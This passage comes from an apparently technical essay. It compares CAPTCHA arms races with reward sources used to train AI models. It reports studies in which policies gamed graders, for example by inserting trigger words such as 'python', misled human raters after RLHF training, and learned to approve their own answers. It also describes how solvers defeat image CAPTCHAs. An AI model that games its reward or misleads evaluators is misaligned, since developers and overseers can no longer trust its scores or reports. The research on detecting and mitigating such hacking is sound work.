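A solver can also learn from CAPTCHA pictures without any grades if it has another source of answers. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) combined the object recogniser that Plesner and colleagues had published with a free vision-language model. The recogniser labels a picture in about 4 milliseconds but can identify only 13 kinds of object. The vision-language model takes 225 milliseconds and can name others. The picture goes to the slower model when the recogniser has low confidence or the puzzle requires an object outside those 13 kinds.

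Together they labelled 85.4% of test pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for the recogniser alone and 80.5% for the slower model alone. The slower model processed only 30% of the pictures. On Google's demonstration page, the combined solver passed all 100 sessions and solved 87.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt.

Every answer from the slower model can also serve as a training label for the recogniser. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about two puzzles' worth, the recogniser identified 96% of the taxis in new pictures. With six pictures of boats it identified only 48%, because a yacht looks little like a rowing boat. Training on boats also made it 15 percentage points worse at identifying the objects it had already been trained on. Each trial used five test pictures, so these percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that asking for a new object won't stop such a solver for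 long if the object always looks much the same.

### Altered pictures and a simulated year

Salman and Bicakci then let an imaginary CAPTCHA operator fight back by altering the pictures. Suppose x is a picture, y its correct label, f the recogniser, and L a measure of the recogniser's error. The operator looks for a change δ that makes

L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible while keeping every pixel close to its original value. The limit was 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too small a change for most people to notice. To find δ, the operator repeatedly nudges each pixel in whichever direction increases the error.

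The altered pictures cut the recogniser's accuracy from 83% to 0%. The slower model's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because the operator had designed the changes to exploit the recogniser's weaknesses. The recogniser could therefore retrain on the altered pictures using the slower model's labels.

| Altered pictures used in retraining | Accuracy with the slower model's labels | Accuracy with true labels |
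|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% |

The solver could collect the 1,794 pictures from about 200 puzzles, which would take about an hour at its usual 17 seconds per puzzle. In 2010 reCAPTCHA stayed ahead of solvers by changing its pictures within weeks, before a new solver could pay for itself, but a solver like this one can adapt without a programmer.

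Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to about 73% with the slower model's labels and to 80% with true ones. The table also overstates the solver's performance, because the alterations in the test pictures were aimed at the old recogniser and a real operator could aim new ones at the retrained version.

The simulated year adds that response. In each of 12 monthly rounds, the operator trains its own copy of the solver's recogniser and designs new alterations against the copy. The solver is given the new pictures, then retrains on them. Salman and Bicakci assumed the operator knew the published recogniser, the training data and the training procedure. They varied whether the solver learned from true labels or from those of the slower model, which labelled about 70% of the altered training pictures correctly. They also varied whether the operator could reproduce the order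 of the solver's training pictures.

| Solver's labels | Training order | Average accuracy before retraining | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | same as the copy's | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| True | different | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Slower model's | same as the copy's | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Slower model's | different | 58.9% | 62.3% |

Retraining brought all four versions back to 60–64% accuracy on average, although in some months accuracy had fallen almost to zero beforehand. With the slower model's labels, average accuracy was only about four points lower before retraining than after. Sending uncertain pictures to the slower model also raised one version's accuracy before retraining from 58.2% to 70.2%.

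These figures are for single pictures and don't translate directly into pass rates for whole puzzles. If a puzzle required nine exact labels, the combined solver's 85.4% accuracy would give a pass rate of about 24%. On the live page it solved 87.9% of puzzles at the first attempt, partly because mistaking a car for a bus doesn't change the answer when the puzzle asks for bicycles. Salman and Bicakci never tried altered pictures in live sessions, so the pass rate for a recogniser with 60% accuracy is unknown.

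### How wrong labels protected the solver

It seems odd that a teacher who is wrong 30% of the time should protect a solver as well as a perfect one. The explanation is that the operator can't attack the solver directly. It designs its alterations against a copy, and they work on the solver only if the two have similar weaknesses. For a small change δ, the solver's error increases by roughly

δ · ∇L_solver

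where ∇L_solver gives the direction in which changes to the pixels would increase the solver's error fastest. The operator instead chooses δ to follow ∇L_copy. If the two directions agree, the alteration fools both models. If they are unrelated, the effects of the many small pixel changes on the solver mostly cancel out.

At the end of the simulated year, Salman and Bicakci measured how well the directions agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The solver that trained on true labels in the same order as the copy scored 0.42. Changing the order lowered the score to 0.07, and using the slower model's labels in the same order lowered it to 0.02.

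So the wrong labels helped by making the solver different from the copy. Shuffling the training pictures had much the same effect, and doing both added almost nothing. On unaltered pictures, the recogniser was about two to six percentage points less accurate with the wrong labels than with true ones.

Salman and Bicakci suggest that the imperfect teacher may protect slightly better than a perfect one, since 58.9% is higher than 52.9%. But they report no repeat runs of the simulated year, so the difference could be chance. The protection also depends on keeping the solver's choice of model and instructions secret. Anyone can download the slower model, so an operator who worked out both could produce similar labels and train a closer copy.

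### Refreshes the simulation left out

Every month, the simulated operator showed the same kinds of object and asked the same question, changing only the pixels slightly. It also never attacked the slower model, which could do the task from the start and whose labels were good enough for the recogniser to recover. The simulation therefore shows only that refreshing a CAPTCHA fails when it disrupts one part of a solver and leaves another part able to do the task.

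An operator who knew about the slower model could aim alterations at it too. This is untested, but vision-language models can be disrupted. Salman and Bicakci report that Halligan, the solver that ran on GPT-4o, lost between 15 and 50 percentage points when its developers added distractions such as noise and advertising banners, even though these weren't designed to exploit its particular weaknesses.

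Changing the task could also leave the recogniser without a good enough model to learn from. On puzzles that divide one scene into 16 squares, Salman and Bicakci found that the slower model marked objects less precisely than a mid-sized recogniser did. Learning from it would have made the recogniser worse, so the researchers left these puzzles out of the retraining experiments. Even after extensive training, Zhang and colleagues' solver did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. It solved 71.7% of puzzles of the types it had practised but 20.0% across 26 new types, and 5% or fewer on seven of those.

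An average of 20% is still far too high for a site that allows free retries, so the operator would have to choose the new task carefully and check that people can do it. Even then, the task might not keep solvers out for long. Zhang and colleagues used just 600 puzzles of each type for the copying stage, and anyone who can build a generator that imitates the new task could make as many. None of these studies measured how long it would take to build such a generator and train a solver on its puzzles.

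## How far a reward source resembles a CAPTCHA

When researchers train a solver on generated puzzles, the CAPTCHA's checker becomes the solver's reward source. Reward sources for other tasks also resemble CAPTCHAs, because the models they score keep improving, as CAPTCHA solvers do.

*AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of ways to test AI, treats CAPTCHAs as relatives of the Turing test and notes that designers have to update them whenever AI learns to pass. Other researchers have used versions of the Turing test as rewards. But nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between CAPTCHAs and reward sources, so this section offers an argument rather than an established result.

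### How a score changes a policy

A programmatic reward source, or grader, compares an answer with an answer key or runs code against tests. An AI judge often scores an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of GRPO, a common training algorithm. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so before the division each passing answer gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.

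The score is the algorithm's only information about an answer's quality. If one answer passes because it is right and another because it contains a phrase the grader rewards, the algorithm reinforces both equally.

### When a pass stops being evidence

Let β be the probability that the grader accepts good work, and η the probability that it accepts bad work that looks good. The CAPTCHA definition used the same letters for the pass rates of people and programs. If a share g of the work is good, the share of passes that are good is

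gβ / (gβ + (1 − g)η)

The training algorithm subtracts the average score, gβ + (1 − g)η, from each score. Good work then gets (1 − g)(β − η) on average, and bad work gets −g(β − η). The table shows both results for β = 0.9 and equal shares of good and bad work.

| η | Passes that are good | Average push on good work | Average push on bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 64% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
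| 0.9 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47% | −0.05 | +0.05 |

At η = 0.9, a pass is no evidence of whether the work is good, so training doesn't favour good work over bad. Above 0.9, a pass is evidence that the work is bad, and training reinforces the wrong behaviour. This can happen if a grader rejects some correct answers because of their format but always accepts a particular trick.

The share of good answers changes how likely a passing answer is to be good, but not the direction of training. If only one answer in ten is good and η = 0.1, half of the answers that pass are bad. Training still improves the policy, because a good answer is nine times as likely to pass as a bad one.

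Rad and colleagues derived the same threshold for GRPO, calling β − η by its standard name, Youden's index. They then tested it by training a small model to write Python while randomly flipping the test verdicts. With accurate verdicts, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from about 13% to 21%. The share barely changed when β − η was 0 and fell almost to zero when it was −0.1.

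### Does η rise with capability?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models judge each other's answers without an answer key. One judge rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one. In the notation above, η rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Most judges accepted correct solutions at a high rate, and slightly more often when a strong model wrote them. The researchers found that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the whole solution.

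This comparison supports the assumption that η rises, but it compares different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which partly offsets the effect. Suppose β stays at 0.9, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%. Then 55% of the weak model's passing answers are good, compared with 81% of the strong model's. But β − η falls from 0.58 to 0.07, which makes the grader almost useless for further training. A developer who checked only a sample of passing answers would see their quality improve and could miss this decline.

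The rate also depends on the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems can successfully oversee a stronger one, using Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general capability, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debating game but 9–14% in three other games.

### What two numbers leave out

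The two-number model assigns all bad work the same acceptance rate, but a policy can learn which kind of bad work passes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that accepted every correct answer and any answer containing the word "python". Because β was 1, β − η could never fall below zero. The two-number model therefore predicts that training would stall at worst, but accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

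The models had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result. At the start they solved only about a fifth of the problems, so writing "python" earned much more reward than attempting the arithmetic. Once every answer contained the word, right and wrong answers received the same reward.

When the grader rewarded the trigger word "Certainly" instead, the models put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below its usual maximum. So a grader's average error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the outcome. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers* from a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it, even if they are rare at first.

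This also limits what the CAPTCHA comparison can predict. A site can use a solver's pass rate to estimate roughly how many bots will get in, but a developer who knows that a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers still doesn't know whether the policy can learn to produce more of the bad answers it accepts.

### How long a grader stays valid

A grader's error rates also change over time. Suppose the developer refreshes the grader every R days and the policy begins to exploit each new version after D days. The share of time for which the grader is valid is

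min(1, D / R)

If a grader is replaced every 30 days (R) and takes 60 days to defeat (D), it stays valid throughout. If D is 2, it is valid for two days in every 30, or about 7% of the time. In 2010 reCAPTCHA resembled the first case, because it changed its pictures before a new solver could pay for itself.

The formula applies only if every refresh closes the old exploit and makes the policy start its search again. If the new versions have the same weakness, an exploit that takes 60 days to develop will appear on day 60 despite the refresh on day 30, and later refreshes won't remove it. Refreshing CAPTCHAs failed in this way against general image models, which could read the new puzzles as well as the old ones.

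Training should be measured in updates (rounds of adjustment to the policy) and samples (graded answers) rather than days, because a policy learns only while it is being trained. Egashira and colleagues used 256 samples per update. At that rate, a trick that appears by chance in one answer out of 10,000 would first turn up after about 39 updates on average, and the algorithm would then need more updates to make it common. Running the same training on faster computers would shorten D in days without changing it in updates.

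Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured D in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving an AI judge a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. They trained a policy against the judge in eight settings. Exploitation began as early as update 68 and as late as update 478, and in two settings it never began. A judge replaced every 300 updates would have been valid 23% of the time in the fastest case and all of the time in the slowest.

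Setting a schedule in advance would be hard, because the policy began exploiting the same type of bias much sooner on some tasks than on others. It began exploiting the preference for certain words at update 116 when training on instruction-following, but only at update 460 on medical questions. The policy tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training on the real task then made the feature more common.

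A developer could instead update the grader when it starts to fail. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and another, the auditor, to detect them. It updates the auditor at fixed intervals at first, and later only when recent exploits are fooling it. Similarly, a website might change its CAPTCHA when the overall pass rate looks wrong. But the auditor's failures are visible because the other model is trained to produce exploits, whereas in ordinary training nobody knows in advance which answers are exploits.

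Looking for exploits before the policy finds them is an older idea. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to search for weaknesses in a learned grader, then having users review the failures and add them to the grader's training data. It warned that the extra data might cost too much. Such a search would make the arms race proactive instead of reactive, in the terms of *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning. CAPTCHA designers mostly reacted to attacks that had already worked.

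A grader that is valid only 7% of the time can still be useful. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed graders with an accurate one. Using the accurate grader once every ten updates largely rescued the runs that would otherwise have levelled off. In those runs, the flawed grader eventually accepted almost everything, so it gave the policy no direction and the occasional accurate scores could steer it. In the "python" run, the flawed grader pushed the policy the wrong way, and the accurate one prevented collapse only when it was used every second update. The damage therefore depends on what the grader rewards when it isn't valid, which the timing formula leaves out.

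### A machine pass can be a success

A CAPTCHA fails whenever a program passes it, however well the program reads, whereas an AI developer wants a policy to pass by learning the task. Website owners can measure η by running programs against their own test and counting the passes. A developer also has to find out which passing answers are good, and may have no better grader to check them with.

In one experiment, training a model to fool the judge also made its answers more accurate. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used a form of Turing test as the reward. A small model answered questions, and a stronger model estimated the probability that each answer was its own. The small model's reward rose with that probability, and it was not given any correct answers during training. It became better at passing for the stronger model, and its accuracy on new questions rose by 5.4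 to 13.0 percentage points in four subjects, including mathematics and programming.

This worked because the stronger model tended to claim correct answers. But accuracy often peaked before training ended, while the rate of fooling kept rising.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write as a particular person would. An AI judge compared the model's message with the person's real one and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that the person had written the model's version. In early trials the model learned to seem "more human" than the human. The researchers treated this as reward hacking and gave no extra reward for scores above 5. They could recognise the problem because they knew that a perfect imitation should score no better than the original, but most graders have no such natural limit.

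The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a grader checking only final answers can't distinguish a correct answer the model worked out from one it copied from a stolen answer key.

### Who knows the answer, and who controls the solver

Some training tasks closely resemble CAPTCHAs because the program that generates the problem starts with the answer. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the program that generated the sums also had the totals, so the researchers could measure exactly what their flawed graders did.

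The resemblance weakens as the work becomes more open-ended. Even with an answer key, a grader may reject a correct answer that is written differently. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For an essay or medical advice, there may be no key at all. The grader then resembles the prose CAPTCHA that von Ahn's group couldn't build, because it has to judge work without any advantage over the model that wrote it.

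But developers have much more control than website owners. A website owner sees only the solver's visits, while a developer can read every answer, restore an earlier version of the policy, repair the grader and train again. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for exploits in training logs, and Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited the judge. The logs may also contain the policy's written reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the research nonprofit MIRI, cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit.

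However, training optimises the policy directly against the grader. For most of the history of CAPTCHAs, a person had to notice a weakness and think it worth writing a program to exploit. In training, if an exploit turns up by chance and scores well, the algorithm makes it more common whether or not anyone has noticed it, and the developer pays for the search. A developer therefore has better means of detecting and undoing an exploit than a website does, but also more reason to expect one.

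### Retries and repeated sampling

Repeated sampling, where a developer has a model write answers until one passes, closely resembles free retries on a CAPTCHA. Suppose the tries are independent, 5% of the model's answers are good, and the grader accepts all of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. Each answer then has a 9.75% chance of passing, so the model has a 99.4% chance of passing within 50 tries. But an answer that passes has only a 51% chance of being good, whether it passes on the first try or the fiftieth.

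Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that when a checker passes some wrong answers, repeated sampling can only reach a limited accuracy, however much computing power it uses. When they penalized these wrong answers on programming tasks, the best number of tries was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted however many answers a model wrote.

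As with CAPTCHAs, requiring work to pass several checks instead of one can better separate good work from bad, but only if the checks make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges shared so many errors that their combined votes were about as informative as two independent ones.

A reward source resembles a CAPTCHA less closely when repeated samples also train the policy. A failed CAPTCHA attempt usually just wastes a little time, whereas a failed answer in GRPO makes similar answers less likely. Repeated sampling in training therefore gives the policy more attempts and makes the later ones more likely to pass.

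### Paid solvers and persuaded raters

CAPTCHAs and reward sources can both fail when people are involved, but in different ways. A worker paid to solve a CAPTCHA does solve it, so the grading works as intended. A human rater is the grader, and makes a mistake when a policy persuades them that a bad answer is good. The cases are alike only in that a real person's involvement no longer guarantees what it once did.

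Better-informed raters could reduce persuasion. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people find AI output harder to check as tasks become more complex, and they look for ways AI could help. But no change to the grading would stop a paid worker. A stolen answer key is a closer counterpart to the paid worker than persuasion is, because the answer is correct but somebody else produced it.

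### Lenient grading and partial credit

A grader that accepts near misses in training has the weakness reCAPTCHA had when it accepted selections with one wrong picture. When Egashira and colleagues accepted sums close enough to the right total, almost every answer passed by about update 50, and the models stopped improving well short of full accuracy. Accepting errors on only one side of the total made the grader stricter but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the models to aim too high or too low.

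A reward source closely resembles a CAPTCHA when a near miss earns full marks, because the policy then has no reason to do better. The resemblance is weaker when a near miss earns only partial credit. A website gains little from partial credit except fewer annoyed visitors, but a policy that almost never succeeds may need it to learn anything. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the stronger model's judgments rewarded partly correct answers, and this trained the small model better than strict right-or-wrong scoring did on common-sense questions and database queries. Partial credit can also create loopholes, as it did in CaptchaArena.

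### Hidden scores and secret graders

A developer can hide a grader's code and instructions from the policy, as Google hides its risk formula from visitors, but the policy can still learn from the scores what the grader rewards. Secrecy therefore protects a grader no better than it protected reCAPTCHA's tick-box. Egashira and colleagues tested a grader that rejected every answer in English, without telling the models this rule. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

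The hidden grader closely resembles a CAPTCHA as long as the policy receives its scores. But a developer can also keep a second grader out of training and use it only to check the results. A website can't do quite the same, because its score has to affect what happens to the visitor. The second grader loses some of its independence if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the policy, because each choice favours versions that happen to benefit from its mistakes.

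## Experiments on reward sources facing stronger policies (2022–2026)

Most experiments on reward sources since 2022 check a policy's answers with a second, better grader that isn't used in training, so their results are only as reliable as that grader.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises against a reward model for too long. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold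 model scored the policy's answers.

The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours answers it would originally have given less often. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score fits two formulas:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

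R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Quality peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The entire gain is gone at twice the peak distance in the first case and about 2.7 times in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

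Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

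√min(log M, K)

The distance a policy can usefully move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles that distance and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Training on human approval

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defined quality, so the policy couldn't mislead it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that trained models can mislead people. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model of human preferences.) They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using models of human judgment as the source of reward. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because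 evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced a given answer or program before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
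|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. The questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. It therefore shows η, the acceptance rate of bad work, rising within a single policy during training, whereas Zhou and colleagues had compared different models. η rose without the policy getting better at the task, because the policy learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the tests people were likely to try.

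These were small models, and the evaluators worked under strict time limits, so more time or help might have reduced their errors. An earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who could consult an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or unaided people. But the researchers did not train a policy to win those people's approval, so the advantage might not survive such training. Outsiders also have little evidence about how reliable raters are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed.

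### Retraining the reward model

Aouad and colleagues' law assumes that nobody uses the policy's later behaviour to choose which answers to compare. A developer can instead collect new preferences on the answers the policy has learned to write and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process, again using a large reward model in place of people.

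Retraining helped. When the policy moved very far from its starting point, its gold score turned negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, but each round requires more training than the last. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches of preferences, compared with four if each uses only the newest batch.

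Resetting the policy to its original state at the start of each round was the most reliable choice, though it limited how much the policy could learn. When the researchers instead carried the policy forward, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Resetting also makes the policy restart its search for exploits, as the timing model assumes.

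Retraining a reward model on known exploits may leave others. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to reply as a clinical counsellor and collected examples of the habits that its reward model wrongly favoured. They added about 15,000 pairs targeting those habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained against it again scored higher as its replies got worse, this time mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not reveal the problem, at 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. The solver in the simulated year of CAPTCHA refreshes likewise recovered from each change.

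Baldo and colleagues had more success with refreshing the grader during training. Every five updates, a language model read 32 of the policy's answers, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one new penalty. A smaller model checked every answer against the current list. The reward was

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

| Task | Grader | Best benchmark score | Score near the end |
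|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Story writing | reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Story writing | with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties prevented most of the decline but required an extra check on every answer. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared. The language model that proposed the penalties also scored the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but a different model, Kimi K3, ranked the two policies in the same order.

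### Critics, self-grading and frozen monitors

Another way to keep a grader up to date is to train part of it alongside the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their policy solved mathematics problems, then acted as a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. A weaker, fixed AI judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If a share r of the votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic 1 − r.

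Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The added stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

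The critic slowed training because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and use half of each batch to train the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for legitimate explanation. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

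A policy that grades its own answers can raise its reward by grading more leniently. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model wrote and graded answers while training changed both abilities. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 updates, apparently because it had learned to approve everything. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by training a separate judge on an agent's live work, using tasks whose outcomes a program can check, and freezing the judge before its verdicts become the agent's reward.

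A fixed grader can sometimes keep working as the policy it grades improves. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) supplemented the reward from coding tests with a monitor prepared from an earlier version of the model. Although the monitor stayed fixed, hacking remained low in all three runs over 720 updates. The policies also passed more held-out tests without hacking than policies trained only on the coding-test reward.

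### What sways an AI judge

Some AI judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of these flaws a policy exploits first. For each flaw they calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded examples per update:

exposure = answers per update × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

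If the policy writes 256 answers per update, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes the judge 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. A pattern that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main experiments with seven judges, and in 12 of those experiments the policy exploited a flaw. The first flaw it came to exploit had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In four further runs they blocked one flaw with a rule, and the policy exploited another each time. They had correctly predicted which one in three of the four.

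The researchers had planted these patterns in the policy before reinforcement learning. Without planting, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and training runs showed no exploitation within 300 updates. A judge's flaw can therefore stay harmless while the policy almost never produces the pattern. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and an accepted fake stood out more from the rest of its group.

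However, counting exploits at the start of training doesn't predict when they will become dominant. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting policy could begin hacking at very different times under different training recipes. Lyu and colleagues compared flaws within a run rather than runs with different recipes, so the two results are compatible.

Other judges reward superficial features of answers that do have content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge favoured certain technical terms, so an automatic optimiser made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

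A judge with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on the cases that training will exploit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reported judge accuracy of about 97% overall but roughly 60–70% on ambiguous answers. If such answers earn undeserved rewards, training will make them more common, and the overall figure will then overstate the judge's accuracy.

Rubrics can add another weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when the reward is a weighted average of separate criteria, a policy can miss a critical one and recover the points on easier ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each update, so that the policy never optimises exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training.

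### How much a stronger judge helps

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics against various judges without an answer key, in 12 combinations. No combination improved average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, but the judges accepted a growing share of the answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded that share.

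Better judges limited the loss of accuracy. The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, started at 33% accuracy. When it was trained against a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy fell to 9%, and the judge eventually accepted every answer. When it was trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, its accuracy ended at 33% and the judge's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not detectably help the smaller one. The weak judge therefore explains the smaller policy's fall to 9%, but the lack of improvement under the stronger judge may have another cause.

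Wang also asked whether a judge's lead over the policy matters more than its absolute quality. In one planned comparison, the pair with the larger lead failed 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that absolute quality matters more. But Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to settle the question, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy they graded.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong grader on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 updates, they measured the share of the policy's newly credited rubric criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

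| Grader | Undeserved new credit, medicine | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but far fewer. Both sometimes gave credit to answers that met only half of a criterion or discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

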